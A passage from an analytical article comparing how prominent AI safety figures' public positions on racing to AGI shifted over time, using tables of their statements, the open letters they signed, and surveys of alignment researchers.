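Bostrom's position is also older than it looks. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group as the discussion of races, records that in his 2014 book he already considered speed better for people alive today, who might otherwise die before new technology could save them. The main change is whose interests he puts first. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. He has since said that he would not, all things considered, endorse the narrower moral view that puts people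 alive today first, and he draws no policy recommendation from the paper.

Bostrom has also not come out in favor of one country beating another. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposed that companies build AGI under government rules while investors from many countries own their shares, which would serve his old aim of spreading the benefits. He described the model as "basically the status quo" and put it forward without much conviction. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the 2026 paper, is more hopeful about firm limits. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argued that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible.

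### Seven people compared

The table below compares earlier and later public statements by seven people. Yudkowsky's later statement is his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Aschenbrenner's earlier statement is a 2020 economics paper that, according to Bostrom's summary, argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it increases near-term danger.

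| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2014: races lead projects to neglect safety, so they should collaborate | 2026: move quickly to AGI, then be ready to pause briefly | Towards speed, but not towards national racing |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | About 1998: reach superhuman AI as fast as possible | 2025: ban advanced AI worldwide | From speed to a ban |
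| Dario Amodei | 2017: a US–China race could cause safety catastrophes | 2024: democracies should secure a lead; 2026: slow down, but stay ahead | Towards a democratic lead, then partly towards slowing |
| Max Tegmark | 2017, through his institute: teams should cooperate on safety | 2024: a race to superintelligence is suicidal | None on racing, but a stricter remedy |
| Yoshua Bengio | May 2023: extinction risk should be a global priority | October 2026: people who prioritise safety should leave frontier companies | Further from the companies |
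| Katja Grace | 2022: slowing AI down is probably worth considering | 2026: talk of a race misleads people about whether to compete | None |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2020: faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run | 2024: the United States should win first and negotiate afterwards | None |

Only Amodei moved towards supporting a democratic lead, and he says he had long held that view without talking about it. Aschenbrenner, the other leading advocate in 2024, had not publicly opposed racing before. Yudkowsky changed the most, in the opposite direction. Justen quotes him in about 1998 calling the fastest possible route to superhuman AI "the Interim Meaning of Life", but by 2001 he was working on how to make such an AI benevolent. Bengio also says he changed his mind about the danger after ChatGPT appeared.

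Seven well-known people are not a representative sample, and some of their statements are only loosely comparable. For example, Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper is about economic growth in general, and Bengio's 2023 entry is a one-sentence statement he signed.

Holden Karnofsky does not fit in the table because his 2025 interview was about why companies race, not whether they should. He did change his mind about AI risk, having sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. His move to Anthropic in 2025 is consistent with his 2022 argument that cautious developers have to keep up with reckless ones, so it does not show that he changed his mind about racing.

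### What people signed

The mass statements involved far more people, but they made different requests. Amodei's response to four of them shows why comparing lists of names can mislead:

| Statement | Request | Did Amodei sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful models for at least six months | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Yes |
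| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down | Yes |

Amodei seems to have signed statements that described a danger or asked for an option, and refused to sign those that asked developers to stop. This is a simpler explanation than three changes of mind in a little over three years, which his signatures alone would suggest. The extinction statement published by the Center for AI Safety was a single sentence comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention speed, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it alongside Bengio.

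People changed what they asked for more than how they saw the problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) points out that the pause letter had already warned of a race to the bottom on safety. The employees who signed the 2026 statement described much the same pressure.

A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the pause letter about their motives. Every interviewee read and approved the description of their views, but Struckman and Kupiec still warned that no paper could portray those views perfectly.

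Employers influence who signs. Others probably shared the fears of the employee who told Tegmark he was worried about his career, so the 2025 list probably understates support inside the companies. Even on the July 2026 statement, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, nearly a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys can reach people who never sign anything. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey by AE Studio, a company that studies neglected approaches to alignment. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with experts. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* is the forum poll quoted in reply to the complaint about Camp A.

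| Source | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Agree or disagree: "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" | More than 60% agreed |
| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024 | 17 experts | Open-ended interviews on strategy | Some called fuelling a race a mistake, others called campaigning for a pause one |
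| *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, August 2025 | 39 forum users | Choose a place on a scale of 21 policies | 60% for a permanent ban or some kind of pause, 5% for speeding up a safer American laboratory |

The AE Studio survey is the best evidence that most alignment researchers did not want to race in 2024. Its respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 percent helped to lead an alignment organisation. But *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* explains that AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people worried about AI gather. The question was also worded broadly, and Berg conceded that it does not distinguish supporters of a full pause from supporters of a slowdown. Amodei's position of September 2026 would count as agreement, even though he still wants the United States to stay ahead.

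In the forum poll, 5 percent is two people. About 70 percent of the 27 voters in a companion poll thought it acceptable to work at an AI company, and roughly half of that group accepted work on making AI more capable. A person can want a pause and still tolerate a job that speeds AI up, so where people work is a poor measure of their opinions.

Neither survey reports views on export controls, and such a result would be hard to interpret because people who want a halt may also support controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for a global halt, lists tight chip controls as one way to keep AI development concentrated in the United States, where the government might find a halt easiest to impose.

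Experts agree more about precautions than about speed. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, polled 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society and found overwhelming support for outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities. People can support these measures whether or not they favor racing.

Priorities among possible AI catastrophes may be shifting. In February 2026, 43 of 59 people surveyed at a summit for leaders in the field wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on preventing AI itself from taking over. People who worry more about dictatorship have more reason to want democracies to lead in AI, but some may fear their own government or the AI companies more than Beijing. People can also want more work on a neglected danger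 without thinking it the worse one. Critics objected that the guests came largely from one part of the field.

Differences between separate surveys can look like changes of opinion when no one has changed their mind. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 active effective altruists, who rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. In a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with a larger sample replied that the most engaged effective altruists gave AI risk higher priority than either of those causes. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while the other survey asked how much of the movement's resources each should get.

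### Newcomers and prominent voices

About 60 percent of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey had worked in the field for less than two years, so few of them could have abandoned a position they held in 2014. Berg adds that about 75 percent had more than a year's experience, so roughly a third of the sample entered the field in the year around ChatGPT's launch.

At least a third of these newcomers must have supported a pause or slowdown. Otherwise, total support could not have exceeded 60 percent, even if every longer-serving researcher had been in favour.

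Many other newcomers joined AI companies. Anthropic had seven founders in 2021. Five years later it had more than 5,000 employees, judging by the share of its staff who signed the July 2026 statement. Most of these employees probably do not count as AI safety thinkers, but they chose to work for a company whose strategy requires it to stay at the frontier. Governments also recruited newcomers after Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023.

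Newcomers' values may matter as much as the arguments they hear. AE Studio could predict respondents' views on pausing better than chance from their personalities and moral values, and how much they valued liberty was the most useful predictor. A field's average opinion can therefore shift when it starts recruiting different kinds of people, even if nobody changes their mind.

The most prominent voices also have far more money than the groups campaigning for a pause. PauseAI, one such group, had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, according to its fundraising appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was worth 25 times that budget per year. Amodei's essays also draw replies from other chief executives and China's commerce ministry.

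People in the field also misjudge one another's views. Most researchers in AE Studio's survey did not expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. Some described the field as insular and too heavily influenced by a few thought leaders. *Big Picture AI Safety* suggests that one reason for these misjudgments is that many opinions circulate only in lunchtime conversations at AI laboratories and shared offices. Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' views on timelines may also misjudge their views on racing.

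Online debates can mislead in the other direction, because discontented people, such as the forum user who complained about Camp A, have more reason to post. The surveys are a better guide to what quieter people think, but they begin in 2024, so they don't show whether those people held the same views ten years earlier.
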